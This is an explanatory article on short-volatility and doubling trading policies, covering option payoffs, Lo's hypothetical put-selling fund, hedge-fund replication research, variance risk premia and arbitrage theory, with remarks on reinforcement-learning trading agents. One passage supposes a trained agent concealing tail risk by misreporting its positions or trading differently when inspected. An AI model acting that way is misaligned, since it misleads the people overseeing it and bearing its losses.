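# Short-volatility and martingale policies: steady rewards with hidden tail risk

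## What are short-volatility and martingale policies?

Short-volatility and martingale policies are trading strategies that earn a small gain most of the time but occasionally lose far more than they usually make. A policy is a rule that a trader or program uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. A person can write one by hand, or an algorithm can learn one by trial and error. A short-volatility policy gains when prices stay calm and loses heavily when they move sharply. Traders usually follow one by selling options, which work much like insurance contracts. A martingale policy raises the stake after each loss so that one win recovers everything lost so far. It can also be called a "doubling policy", which avoids confusion with the quite different meaning of "martingale" in mathematics.

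Financial economists have studied the two together for some time. *Informationless Trading* (Brown, Gallagher and colleagues, 2004) treats both as one kind of trading, which requires only public information but makes a fund manager look skilled until a big loss occurs. More recently, researchers have begun to train software agents to trade for profit. Profits over a calm period look the same whether they come from skill or from exposure to a large loss that hasn't happened yet, so such an agent might well learn one of these policies without anyone intending it.

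### Selling a put

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price (the strike price) up to a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start, and the seller keeps it whatever happens. SIFMA (2024), the US securities industry's trade association, describes investors ordinarily buying puts as insurance against a fall in the price of a stock they continue to hold. If the put's owner chooses to sell, the seller of the put must buy the shares at the strike price, however little they are worth by then.

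The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator's staff, has a worked example with a stock at $72, a strike price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 a share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the premium comes to $220. The bulletin follows the buyer's fortunes. The seller's, at expiry and before commissions, are the mirror image:

| Stock price at expiry | Seller pays out | Seller's profit |
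|---|---|---|
| $75 | $0 | +$220 |
| $70 | $0 | +$220 |
| $67.80 | $220 | $0 |
| $65 | $500 | −$280 |
| $60 | $1,000 | −$780 |
| $40 | $3,000 | −$2,780 |

The seller makes at most $220, whether the stock is at $75 or $750. Each dollar the stock falls below $70 costs the seller $100. If it falls to $40, the loss exceeds the premiums from twelve such contracts.

The right premium depends on the stock's price relative to the strike price, the time left, and how much the stock is likely to move. The first two are known, but future price moves have to be estimated. Traders therefore run the pricing formula backwards to find the size of future price moves that would justify the premium buyers are actually paying. This is called the implied volatility. The VIX is an index of implied volatility for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Cboe, the exchange operator that publishes the VIX,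 computes it from the quoted prices of S&P 500 puts and calls at many strike prices, all with about a month to run, and expresses it as a yearly percentage. A VIX of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.7 per cent in the S&P 500's return over the next thirty days.

Implied volatility includes a risk premium as well as a forecast. The Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) splits the VIX, in theory, into expected volatility and a risk premium, which option sellers collect. On average, implied volatility exceeds the volatility that follows, and the gap, called the variance risk premium, is the seller's expected pay for bearing risk. Selling puts is therefore not inherently foolish. An insurer that charges more than its expected claims also makes money in the long run, if it survives the bad years. The same article compares long bets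 on calm markets to "collecting pennies in front of a steamroller", which describes the shape of the payoff but omits that the pennies may be fair pay for the risk.

A trader can also be short volatility without trading options. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, constructed a hypothetical fund that trades only shares and cash. The fund holds 5,850 shares of one stock when the price is $40.25 and 33,013 a week later, when the price has dropped to $36.50. It sells shares as the price recovers. These trades reproduce, step by step, the payoff of having sold a put with a strike price of $25, though a casual reader of the position reports would see a bargain hunter buying when prices fall. The designer of a software agent therefore can't rule out short-volatility behaviour just by excluding options from what the agent can trade.

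### Doubling after a loss

Take a fair coin and a gambler who bets 1 on heads. If it comes up tails she bets 2, then 4, then 8, and after any win she goes back to 1. Suppose she has 15 to lose, which is enough for four tosses:

| First heads on toss | Stakes along the way | Result of the round | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | +1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | +1 | 1/8 |
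| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | +1 | 1/16 |
| none in four | 1, 2, 4, 8 | −15 | 1/16 |

In fifteen rounds out of sixteen she wins 1, and in the remaining one she loses 15, so her expected gain is zero, the same as if she had never doubled. Each toss is independent of the earlier ones, however she stakes. Doubling only rearranges the outcomes into many small wins and one large loss.

A trader in a market adjusts a holding instead of placing separate bets. Brown, Gallagher and colleagues model a trader who borrows to buy a risky asset and aims for a set profit. When the price falls, he borrows more and buys enough for a single rise to recover the loss and reach the target. After that rise, he sells back down to his starting position. Suppose the price moves 10 per cent up or down each period, and the trader starts with $100 in the asset and wants a profit of $10. After one fall he is down $10 and needs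 $200 in the asset, so that the next rise earns $20. After a second fall he is down $30 and needs $400. The holding doubles after each fall, as the gambler's stake did, and is limited only by how much lenders will let him borrow.

The gambling sense of "martingale" is older than the mathematical one. *The Origins of the Word "Martingale"* (Mansuy, 2009) traces the doubling strategy to a French dictionary of 1750, which described it for players of the card game faro. The mathematician Jean Ville borrowed the term from gamblers for his thesis, and Joseph Doob, who reviewed the thesis, adopted it in his own classic book. In probability theory, a martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The fortune of anyone betting on a fair coin is a martingale in this sense, whether she doubles her stake after losses, halves it or always bets 1.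 The mathematical term therefore describes the fairness of the game rather than the player's strategy.

### Policy, episode and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After its actions it receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its policy towards whatever brings more total reward. An episode is one finite run over which the agent collects reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game as an example of interaction that breaks naturally into episodes. Trading has no natural end, so the designer has to choose one. In *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026), an episode is two weeks of trading.

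A trading environment is the simulated market in which the agent practises. It needs a source of prices, a list of what the agent observes, a set of permitted trades, some charge for trading and a formula for the reward. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test environments, has a compact example that uses historical prices for the euro against the dollar. The agent observes the last 60 price changes, some calendar features and its own current position. Its reward at time t is

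r(t) = a(t−1) × [p(t) − p(t−1)] − λ × |a(t) − z(t)|

where p is the price, a the position the agent chooses, z the position it already has and λ a constant fee. In words: profit from the last price change, minus the cost of changing position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) is plainer still and uses the change in the value of the portfolio. In the two-week episodes of the *Hamiltonian Flow* paper the reward is realised profit, so the rewards of an episode add up to its total profit or loss. None of these formulas has a term for a loss that could have happened and did not.

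The permitted trades matter as much as the reward. Each action in the *Gym4ReaL* environment commits the same fixed sum, so an agent cannot raise its stake after losing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, the agent may buy up to a set number of shares at each step, so it could keep adding to a falling stock while its funds last. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that backtests commonly replay a fixed history and assume that the agent's own orders do not move prices. This assumption favors a doubling policy, because its orders are largest after a run of losses.

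### A toy game

A very small game keeps the shape of these payoffs and drops everything else. Each step pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −150 with probability 0.01. The expected reward per step is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

so over a hundred steps a player should expect to lose 51, although 99 steps in 100 show a gain. A policy of never playing earns zero and does better. But a player has better than a one-in-three chance of getting through a hundred steps without meeting the loss at all.

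If the rare loss were −99 and everything else stayed the same, the game would be exactly fair. At −50 it would be worth playing, with an expected reward of +0.49 per step. Ordinary steps make up almost the whole record and give a reward of +1 in all three versions, so they carry no information about which version is being played. The original game doesn't match option selling in every respect, because it describes an insurer who charges too little, whereas the variance risk premium suggests that real option sellers have on average charged enough.

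Two standard measures summarise payoffs like these. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) at confidence level α is the average loss in the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes. With a risk-free rate of zero, the toy game's true Sharpe ratio is about −0.03 per step. Its CVaR at the 99 per cent level is 150, because the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are all the big loss. At the 95 per cent level it drops to 29.2, because the worst 5 per cent also include some steps that paid +1. Both measures look far better when calculated from a record that doesn't include the big loss.

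### Same record, different risk

The two families can be nearly impossible to tell apart by their results. A gambler who can afford seven bets, doubling the stake from 1 after each loss (127 in all), wins 1 in about 99.2 per cent of rounds and loses 127 in the rest. This is close to the toy game, so someone who saw only the result of each round could not tell whether the results came from selling insurance or from doubling.

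The two policies take on tail risk in different ways. An option seller takes it on with the first contract, in exchange for the premium. The seller need not do anything more, and the size of any loss depends on the market. A doubler starts with a modest bet and receives no premium for it. His risk comes from doubling after each loss, and it grows every time he does so. An inspector who looked at the books on the first day could find the sold put if she knew what to look for, but she would see nothing alarming in the doubler's opening position unless she knew the rule he follows.

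Short-volatility and martingale policies do overlap in some ways. Lleo and Ziemba, in *How to lose money in derivatives*, note that a sold option's effective size grows at an increasing rate as the market moves against the seller, and Lo's share-trading fund buys as the price falls, much as a doubler does. The fund's buying is still limited, because reproducing a sold put never requires more shares than the put covers. The motives can also differ. Brown, Gallagher and colleagues accept that an option seller may have a real reason to think the options are overpriced, but they find it much harder to explain doubling as trading on information.

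One trader can follow both policies. Nick Leeson was the chief derivatives trader of Barings bank in Singapore until the bank collapsed in February 1995. In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek concluded from exchange data and the official inquiries that he had kept enlarging his position in Japanese stock-index futures as prices fell. He also sold straddles, pairs of a call and a put with the same strike price, which make money for the seller if the market barely moves. Until October 1993 he had always won his losses back. The final loss was $1.4 billion. By then his position was 49 per cent of all open contracts in one of the futures he traded, too large to assume that his orders didn't affect the price.

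### Disclosed, overlooked and concealed tails

A tail loss is a rare loss much larger than the typical gain, named after the thin end of a probability distribution. Exposure to tail losses is not in itself a fault. Lo gives the example of catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters. They sell protection against tail losses with full knowledge of the likely size and frequency of claims, and they hold capital to match. Their tail risk is disclosed and funded, meaning that the people who bear it know about it and can pay.

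Managers and investors can also overlook tail risk without anyone lying about it. In the summer of 1998, Russia defaulted on its government debt, and investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly fell together. According to Lo, few hedge-fund managers or investors had systematically allowed for that possibility before then.

Concealing tail risk means knowing about it and keeping it from the people who will bear the losses. Lo calls selling puts with strike prices far below the market price a well-known trick of unscrupulous managers who want an impressive record quickly. Leeson went further and falsified the books. Days after his office began trading in July 1992, he had the software changed so that account 88888, where he put his unauthorised trades, no longer appeared in the market activity reports.

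Many cases fall between oversight and deceit. Brown, Gallagher and colleagues examined the daily trades of forty successful Australian equity managers and found signs of informationless trading, particularly among those who worked in teams at large decentralised firms and received annual performance bonuses. A manager paid this way gains from good years and has little reason to examine closely what produced them.

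Payoffs alone cannot show whether the seller of a put is a well-capitalised reinsurer, a careless fund or a fraud, since any of them could hold the same position. The same is true of a trained agent. If its training prices happened to contain no crash and it learned to sell insurance, its developers overlooked a tail risk, and a large loss later is not evidence that the agent hid anything. Evidence of concealment would have to be something more like account 88888, such as an agent reporting its positions falsely or trading differently when it is under inspection.

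## Why does selling insurance look so good before a crash?

Lo's share-trading fund was the second of two that he made up. The first did nothing except sell puts on the S&P 500, and he named it Capital Decimation Partners, which rather gives the ending away. Lo ran the strategy on actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 and showed his readers the results before revealing what the fund did:

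| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | +27.0% | +14.0% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

A million dollars invested in the fund would have grown to about $28 million, compared with $4.7 million in the index, and the fund made money in every calendar year. It lost 18.3 per cent in August 1998 and 16.2 per cent in September, around the time of Russia's default, and the two months together cost investors almost a third of their money. But October and November were the best two months in the fund's record, and it finished the year up 87.3 per cent. A prospective investor in 1999 might well have taken the episode as evidence that the manager could handle a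 crisis.

### One month's trade

A put is "out of the money" when its strike price is below the current price, so that it would pay nothing if it expired today. On each monthly expiry date, the fund sells puts that are about 7 per cent out of the money and have at most three months to run. The number it sells depends on margin, the deposit that an exchange requires from option sellers as security. Lo used this rule for each contract:

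margin = 100 × (15% of the index − premium − amount out of the money)

The last term is the index minus the strike price. In his profit table, Lo divides the fund's capital by 1.66 and sells roughly as many contracts as the result will cover, so the fund has $1.66 of capital for each dollar of margin. He considered this rather conservative for a new fund.

The fund opens on 20 December 1991 with $10 million. The index is at 387.04, and a put with a strike price of 360 that expires in March sells for $4.625. The margin is about $2,639 a contract, and the fund sells 2,300 contracts. It collects $1.06 million in premiums for insuring $82.8 million worth of shares, more than eight times its capital.

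Four weeks later the index has risen to 418.86, and the fund could buy back for $1.125 the same put it sold for $4.625. Its profit is 2,300 × 100 × $3.50 = $805,000, or 8.1 per cent. The fund made this without forecasting anything, as the put lost value because the market went up and some of the insurance period passed without a claim.

The fund's next trade matters more than its profit. The old puts are now so far out of the money that their margin has dropped from $6.07 million to $0.65 million, which lets the fund sell another 1,950 puts at a strike price of 390. It now insures about $159 million of shares with $10.8 million of capital. In December, a 19 per cent fall in the index by the March expiry would have wiped out the fund's capital. After a profitable January, a 17 per cent fall would be enough. Both falls were plausible, since the S&P 500 had lost about a fifth of its value in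 a single day in October 1987.

The margin rule makes the fund sell more insurance after calm months and buy some back at a loss after the market falls. In October 1992 the index slipped 2.6 per cent, and puts that the fund had sold for $5.375 rose to $7. The margin on them rose to $10.2 million, but the fund could cover only about $8.1 million, so it had to buy back puts at the higher price, cutting its position from 2,370 to 1,873. The fund lost 2.8 per cent that month, its first monthly loss.

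A reader of the economics blog Econbrowser noticed that Lo's table overstates the profit on the first 2,300 puts by $805,000, in effect counting the January gain twice. Hasanhodzic and Lo (2007), in *Can Hedge-Fund Returns Be Replicated?*, gave lower returns for February and March 1992 (4.8 and 2.3 per cent instead of 9.3 and 4.9). The correction changes little, lowering the monthly average to 3.6 per cent and the total return to 2,560 per cent. They also gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.15, which isn't comparable with the earlier 1.94 because they didn't subtract the risk-free rate.

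### Why the usual risk measures miss the danger

Standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average, and a put seller makes a small gain in a typical month. In the toy game, a run without the rare loss of 150 consists entirely of +1s, so its standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite, even though the game loses money on average.

The standard deviation of Capital Decimation Partners' returns understates the fund's risk, even though its record includes some bad months. August 1998 was 3.8 standard deviations below the fund's average. If returns followed a normal distribution, a month that bad would occur about once in 1,100 years, yet the next month was nearly as bad. Lo worried that many institutions allocate money using average returns and standard deviations, which would lead them to put an unusually large share into a fund like this one.

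Correlation has a different weakness. It averages over all market conditions, while a put seller's losses come almost entirely in one of them. Lo made the point with a model of two funds whose returns are unrelated noise almost all the time. With probability 0.001, a shock hits both of them at once. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of the noise, then

correlation over all periods = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01

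correlation during the shock = 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

An investor who spread her money over many such funds would think she was well diversified, and she would be right until a crash made the funds lose money together. Real funds show a milder version of this. In Lo's data for 1996 to 1999, an index of hedge funds that held emerging-market shares gained about 0.16 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the S&P 500, but lost about 1.49 per cent for each 1 per cent fall.

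Value-at-risk, or VaR, is meant to measure large losses. It is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period, at a stated level of confidence, typically 95 per cent. But 99 steps in 100 of the toy game are gains, so its 95 per cent VaR shows no loss, and would be the same if the rare loss were 15,000 instead of 150. CVaR, which came to 29.2 at the same level, does depend on the size of the rare loss.

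Lo also objected that VaR is usually a single number for all market conditions. Knowing that a portfolio's weekly VaR is $10 million is less useful than knowing that it is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5 per cent or more and $1 million otherwise. The second description captures most of a put seller's risk.

A more basic problem with all these measures is that we have to estimate them from data that contain few or no crashes.

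### How long would a clean record have to be?

Suppose each step carries a probability p of the big loss, independently of the other steps. The chance of a crash-free record over N steps is then

(1 − p)^N

The chance of getting through 100 steps of the toy game without a crash is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. About half of players get through 69 steps, and one in twenty gets through 298.

The formula also limits what anyone can conclude from a clean record. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have given the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance, so a clean record rules out only values of p above roughly 3/N. After 96 clean months, a crash probability of 3 per cent a month, or about one crash every three years, is still consistent with the record.

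The toy game breaks even when p is 1/151, or about 0.66 per cent. To rule out a losing game at the 5 per cent level, a player would need 451 clean steps in a row. Since p is really 1 per cent, she has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing such a run, and if she did, her conclusion would be wrong.

Lo did a similar calculation for someone who estimates the probability of a rare event from how often it has happened. Count the years in which the event occurred and divide by T, the number of years observed. The standard error of this estimate is

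√( p(1 − p) / T )

To get a standard error of one percentage point, set this equal to 0.01 and solve for T:

T = p(1 − p) / 0.01²

If the true probability is 5 per cent a year, T = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001 = 475 years. Even that much data would only narrow the probability to between about 3 and 7 per cent, or between one crash every 33 years and one every 14. With eight years of data, the length of the Capital Decimation record, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, larger than the probability itself, and the chance of seeing no crash at all is 66 per cent. Using daily prices doesn't help much, because it doesn't add any crashes to the record.

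Analysts can use less data if they assume a shape for the distribution of returns, usually the normal one, and estimate only its average and spread. Lo argues that hedge-fund returns are plainly not normal. Assuming a normal distribution replaces the missing information about crashes with a guess that they hardly ever happen.

Selection makes matters worse because investors mostly see the funds that survived, and few databases keep the histories of funds that closed. Lo considered 30 funds with no skill, whose measured performance varies only by luck. If their results are independent, the best of them will have an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.04, slightly better than that of Capital Decimation Partners. Put sellers' results aren't independent, though. If a hundred funds insure the same stock market, all of them will have excellent records after a calm decade, and comparing a fund with its peers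 would not reveal a problem.

### The case for selling anyway

A good record is weak evidence, but that doesn't make selling puts a bad business. Hasanhodzic and Lo liken the fund to a company that sells earthquake or hurricane insurance. People buy homeowner's insurance knowing they will probably get back less than they pay, and a seller with enough capital, like the reinsurers mentioned earlier, can offer such protection openly.

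Option buyers have also paid more than they got back. *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) reviews a long line of research that found large average losses for buyers of stock index options, even after adjusting for the options' exposure to the market. The variance risk premium that sellers collected was therefore real, at least on average and for much of these markets' history.

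It is harder to settle whether the premium was fair pay for the risk. One explanation is that investors in general dislike crashes so much that they will pay much more for protection than they expect to get back from it. The premium is then a reward for bearing a risk that everyone dislikes, and it should last. Another explanation is that relatively few dealers were selling the options, and each charged extra because it already held a lot of the same risk. In that case the premium depends on a shortage of sellers, and it should shrink as more sellers enter the market.

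In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) asked whether a simple rule for selling puts could have matched the performance of hedge funds. Between 1996 and 2010, broad hedge fund indices earned more than the S&P 500 with less volatility. By the standard models, hedge funds as a whole had an alpha (a return beyond what their exposure to known risks would justify) of between 7 and 10 per cent a year before fees, which many people would call skill.

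In the version they preferred, the rule sells one S&P 500 put each month and keeps half of the strike price as capital, invested at the risk-free rate. On 31 January 1996, for example, when the index was at 636, it sold a put with a strike price of 610 for $2.375 and set aside about $302. A month later it bought the put back for $1.875. The 50 cents of profit and $1.315 of interest gave a return of 0.6 per cent.

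Rules like this one matched the hedge fund index closely. Both had similar losses in the crises of 1998 and 2008, stayed roughly flat after the internet bubble burst, and did well in the booms. Part of the match was built in, because Jurek and Stafford set the amount of borrowing so that average returns would agree. They got better evidence by choosing the rules on data up to June 2003 and testing them on the following seven and a half years. For the twelve hedge fund indices most closely tied to shares, the rules' average return differed significantly from the index's in only one case, where selling puts did better than the funds. The rules did poorly for funds that trade currencies, commodities and interest rates, as one would expect. In ordinary regressions, which depend on a close fit in every quarter, the put-selling returns explained nothing beyond the standard factors.

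In the published version of their paper, which uses data up to 2012, Jurek and Stafford (2015) conclude that hedge fund returns are "not reliably distinguishable" from those of mechanical put-selling. Joachim Klement got a similar result in Enterprising Investor's *Dumb Alpha* (2016) by selling puts about 1 per cent out of the money without borrowing. However, he told a reader that he had picked the strike price to fit the index and agreed that this was data mining.

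Jurek and Stafford give reasons why many hedge fund strategies would behave as if the funds were selling puts, though none of this proves that they literally were. A fund that bets on mergers, for instance, collects small gains when deals go through, and deals tend to fail when the stock market drops.

### What return should a seller require?

If hedge funds carry the risk of a put seller, investors should demand the same compensation as a put seller. Required returns are usually calculated with the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which measures risk only by beta, an investment's average sensitivity to the market. Beta can badly understate the risk of selling puts. Jurek and Stafford compared rules that sold puts progressively further out of the money and borrowed more to keep the same average return. The measured beta fell from 0.53 to 0.22, so the CAPM would rate the last rule as the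 safest. But that rule's losses are concentrated in the worst crashes, when the rest of an investor's portfolio is also losing heavily, and Jurek and Stafford regard it as the riskiest.

They therefore calculated the required return directly, from the payoffs in each state of the market and the investor's dislike of large losses. For an endowment with 35 to 50 per cent of its money in hedge funds, the required return was 6.9 to 8.7 per cent a year above the risk-free rate. The CAPM figure was about 3 per cent, which made the little over 6 per cent that investors earned after fees look like a large alpha. Measured against the higher required return, a large investor's alpha was roughly zero and possibly negative.

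The calculation also shows that whether the premium was fair depended on how much of the risk the seller already had. Someone who put half her money into selling puts earned about what she should have required, while someone with a smaller position earned significantly more than she should have required. Puts were overpriced by this measure, but Jurek and Stafford's estimates of the overpricing are at most a tenth of those in earlier research.

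### Has the premium survived?

More recent evidence is less encouraging for sellers. Dew-Becker and Giglio studied monthly option returns from August 1987 onwards and found that option buyers lost heavily relative to the CAPM until around 2010. Since then, the alpha on index options has been indistinguishable from zero, and the alpha of the variance risk premium has shrunk towards zero.

They also examined synthetic options, which reproduce an option's payoff by buying and selling the index every day. Their returns can be calculated back to 1926, long before exchanges listed index options, and buyers would not have lost money in the same way in any part of the century since. If the average shareholder had been willing to pay a lot to avoid crashes, synthetic options should have been costly too. This favours the explanation that a shortage of sellers kept option prices up, although the paper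 acknowledges that the inference needs fairly strong assumptions. Changes in dealers' positions also fit this explanation. Dealers on the Cboe exchange used to hold positions that exposed them to sharp market moves, but since the 2008 financial crisis they have been roughly neutral or have stood to gain from such moves.

Even with zero alpha, put sellers should still earn some of the ordinary reward for holding shares, because a sold put loses money when the market falls. But they could get this reward from an index fund, without the borrowing and the margin calls. Lo's arithmetic also applies to this finding. Fifteen years is a short time to measure anything that depends on crashes, and a modest premium could still exist without showing up in the data.

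*The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) illustrates how much a single episode can matter. It compares the variance implied by the VIX with the variance of individual S&P 500 stocks over twelve months. The resulting premium is related to the usual variance risk premium but is not the same. Of the 368 months of data up to December 2025, the fifteen from October 2008 to December 2009 account for 46 per cent of the squared deviations of this premium from its average. An estimate of its variability made in the summer of 2008 would have included none of those fifteen months.

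### How much capital stands behind the promise?

Even a generous premium is no use to a seller who goes bust before collecting enough of it. Jurek and Stafford define leverage so that a seller with leverage of 1 holds enough cash to pay the full strike price. At leverage 2, their preferred figure, she holds half. They put Capital Decimation Partners at about 7, leaving premiums out of the calculation. For a put that starts 7 per cent out of the money, again ignoring the premium, the share of capital lost at expiry is:

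| Fall in the index | Leverage 1 | Leverage 2 | Leverage 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 20% | 14% | 28% | 98% |
| 30% | 25% | 49% | 173% |

All three sellers hold the same contract, but with different leverage. In a crash, the seller with leverage of 1 does somewhat better than an ordinary shareholder, while the seller with leverage of 7 owes money she doesn't have. Leverage multiplies a seller's average gain over the risk-free rate and her standard deviation by the same factor, so her Sharpe ratio is the same in every column as long as she survives. An investor therefore couldn't tell the sellers apart by Sharpe ratio, and ranking them by return would lead him to pick the most leveraged one.

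James Hamilton, the economist who writes Econbrowser, pointed out that a fund that keeps rolling its profits into larger positions, as in the last column, will eventually lose everything in a market fall. This is true even if each sale is a good bet. In the toy game with a rare loss of 50, the player gains 0.49 per step on average. But if she always bets so much that the rare loss would ruin her, she has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 steps.

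Institutional Investor's *How to Lose a Billion Dollars Without Really Trying* lists Malachite, Ronin Capital, Parplus Partners and Allianz's Structured Alpha funds among those that collapsed in the crash of March 2020. It reports that Malachite left losses twice the size of the fund, which others had to absorb. It also quotes a remark that the Allianz funds had drifted from their mandate and were a poor example of disciplined put-selling, which is a fair distinction.

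Selling insurance is a sound policy if the seller has some reason besides her own results to think that the premium exceeds the expected claims, and can pay the claims in a crash worse than any in her data. A fully funded put seller in the 1990s probably met both conditions. One who starts today can still meet the second, but the evidence for the first is now much weaker. Capital Decimation Partners never met the second, however generous the premiums were. Its investors could have worked this out from the number of contracts and the size of the fund, but not from eight years of returns. They would have needed the manager to show them the puts, rather than disguise them as share trades as in Lo's other fund.

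## Why does doubling after losses almost always win, and what does it cost?

A put seller at least receives a premium. A doubler gets nothing from anyone and still wins almost every time, purely because of how she sizes her bets and when she stops. Take the gambler from the earlier coin game and give her enough money for ten bets instead of four. Her stakes are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which add up to 1,023. If the first heads comes on toss n, she has already lost

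1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−2) = 2^(n−1) − 1

and she now wins 2^(n−1), so she finishes exactly 1 ahead whichever toss it is. She loses only if all ten tosses are tails, which has a probability of 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Her expected gain per round is

(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0

She has about a 91 per cent chance of winning a hundred rounds in a row. If she does, the standard deviation of her results will be zero, although the true standard deviation of a single round is about 32.

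To double her money this way, she needs 1,023 winning rounds in a row, and her chance of getting them is about 37 per cent. If she staked everything on one toss, her chance would be 50 per cent. The doubling plan makes up for its worse odds by letting her keep her earlier winnings when a round fails, so both plans have an average gain of zero.

### House edges and trading costs

Casino bets are worse for the player than a fair coin flip. The standard roulette wheel in *Rational roulette* has 37 compartments, 18 of them red, so an even-money bet on red loses with probability 19/37 and costs the player an average of 1/37 of her stake, or 2.7 per cent. *Long-Term Behavior of Casino Games* (2025) lists this average loss, called the house advantage, as one of the two traditional measures used to describe a casino game.

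If each bet loses with probability q and the player can cover N bets, her expected gain per round is

(1 − q^N) × 1 − q^N × (2^N − 1) = 1 − (2q)^N

With a fair coin, 2q is 1 and the result is zero for any N. With roulette, 2q is 38/37, and a larger bankroll makes the average worse:

| Bets she can cover | Loss if all of them fail | Chance of winning 100 rounds in a row, fair coin | Average result per round, fair coin | Average result per round, roulette |
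|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 4% | 0 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 91% | 0 | −0.31 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.7% | 0 | −0.49 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99% | 0 | −0.70 |

If she can make up to ten bets per round at roulette, she still wins about 99.87 per cent of rounds and has an 88 per cent chance of winning a hundred in a row. The house edge hardly shows in her record, but her expected loss over a hundred rounds is 31 times her opening stake.

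The average is so sensitive because she bets far more than she seems to. With a fair coin, she always places the first stake of 1, places the second stake of 2 half the time, and places the third stake of 4 a quarter of the time. Each of the ten possible bets therefore adds 1 to her average total stake, so she stakes 10 on average to win 1. A fee of 1 per cent on every stake would cost her 0.1 per round on average. It would also turn any win on the seventh toss or later into a loss, since by then she has staked at least 127 and owes at least 1.27 in fees.

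By the same arithmetic, a 51 per cent chance of winning each toss would give her an average gain of 0.18 per round, on an average total stake of about 9.1. But a single bet of 9.1 at those odds has the same expected gain and can't lose more than 9.1. Stock prices have tended to rise over time, so someone who doubles after losses in the stock market may well make money on average. But that gain would come from the rise in prices, and she could have earned it with a fixed holding.

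### What unlimited credit would change

McDonald (2006), in *Notes on Doubling Strategies*, works out what happens if the gambler can never run out of money or time. Heads must come up eventually, and she is 1 ahead when it does, so her expected gain is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

A fair game has become a sure profit. She wouldn't even have to wait long, since the first heads takes two tosses on average.

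If she can cover N bets, she has a 1/2^N chance of losing 2^N − 1, which lowers her expected gain by almost exactly 1, however large N is. Going from ten bets to a thousand makes the loss less likely but larger in nearly the same proportion. The loss drops out of her expected gain only if she has no limit, because its probability is then exactly zero.

McDonald also gives the general rule, the optional sampling theorem. It says that repeated play of a fair game has an expected gain of zero if the player is certain to stop eventually and the expected value of the largest amount she has at risk is finite. The unlimited doubler meets the first condition, because the probability of tails forever is zero, but not the second. Her last and largest stake is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected value, so the total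 is infinite.

This was a problem for mathematical finance, because its standard models let people trade at every instant. In such a model, a trader could bet for half an hour, then a quarter of an hour, then an eighth, and fit infinitely many doublings into one hour. She would have an arbitrage, a sure profit that requires no money of her own, even though every price in the model was fair.

"Fair" here refers to an equivalent martingale measure, which Duffie (1994) describes as, roughly, a set of probabilities under which every security price is a martingale. "Equivalent" means that the same events are possible under these probabilities as under the real ones. Duffie credits *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (Harrison and Kreps, 1979) with introducing the concept in more or less its definitive form. He writes that having such a measure is "essentially" the same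 as having no arbitrage. The qualifier is needed partly because of doubling, which theorists have to exclude by restricting the permitted strategies.

One restriction is to allow only simple strategies. Zame (2022), in *Asset Trading in Continuous Time*, gives a definition that follows Harrison and Pliska. The trader may change her holdings only at a finite list of dates, the holdings must be bounded, and each must depend only on what she knows at the time. Her total gain is then a finite sum of terms of the form

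holding × (next price − current price)

Ignoring interest, each term has an expected value of zero under the martingale measure, so the sum does too. Unlimited doubling does not meet the definition because it requires infinitely many trades and unbounded holdings.

The other restriction is a ban on negative wealth. Dybvig and Huang (1988), in *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans*, showed that this ban is enough to exclude all arbitrage, provided the model has no arbitrage in limits of simple strategies. In the working-paper version, they state this condition as the existence of risk-neutral probabilities (also called a martingale measure) that are valid for all simple strategies. The result holds even if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't build every possible payoff from the available assets. The ban also doesn't rule out any choice that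 people would make under the usual technical condition, which limits the size of positions in an average sense.

At fair prices, a trader whose wealth can't go below zero can't raise her average wealth by trading. If she starts with nothing, she must end with nothing, because any chance of a gain would need some chance of a loss to balance it. The floor can also be below zero, as with a credit line of a billion dollars. *Martingale Measures for Discrete Time Processes with Infinite Horizon* (Schachermayer, 1992) uses a condition called "no free lunch with bounded risk", which requires an absolute bound on a strategy's largest possible loss.

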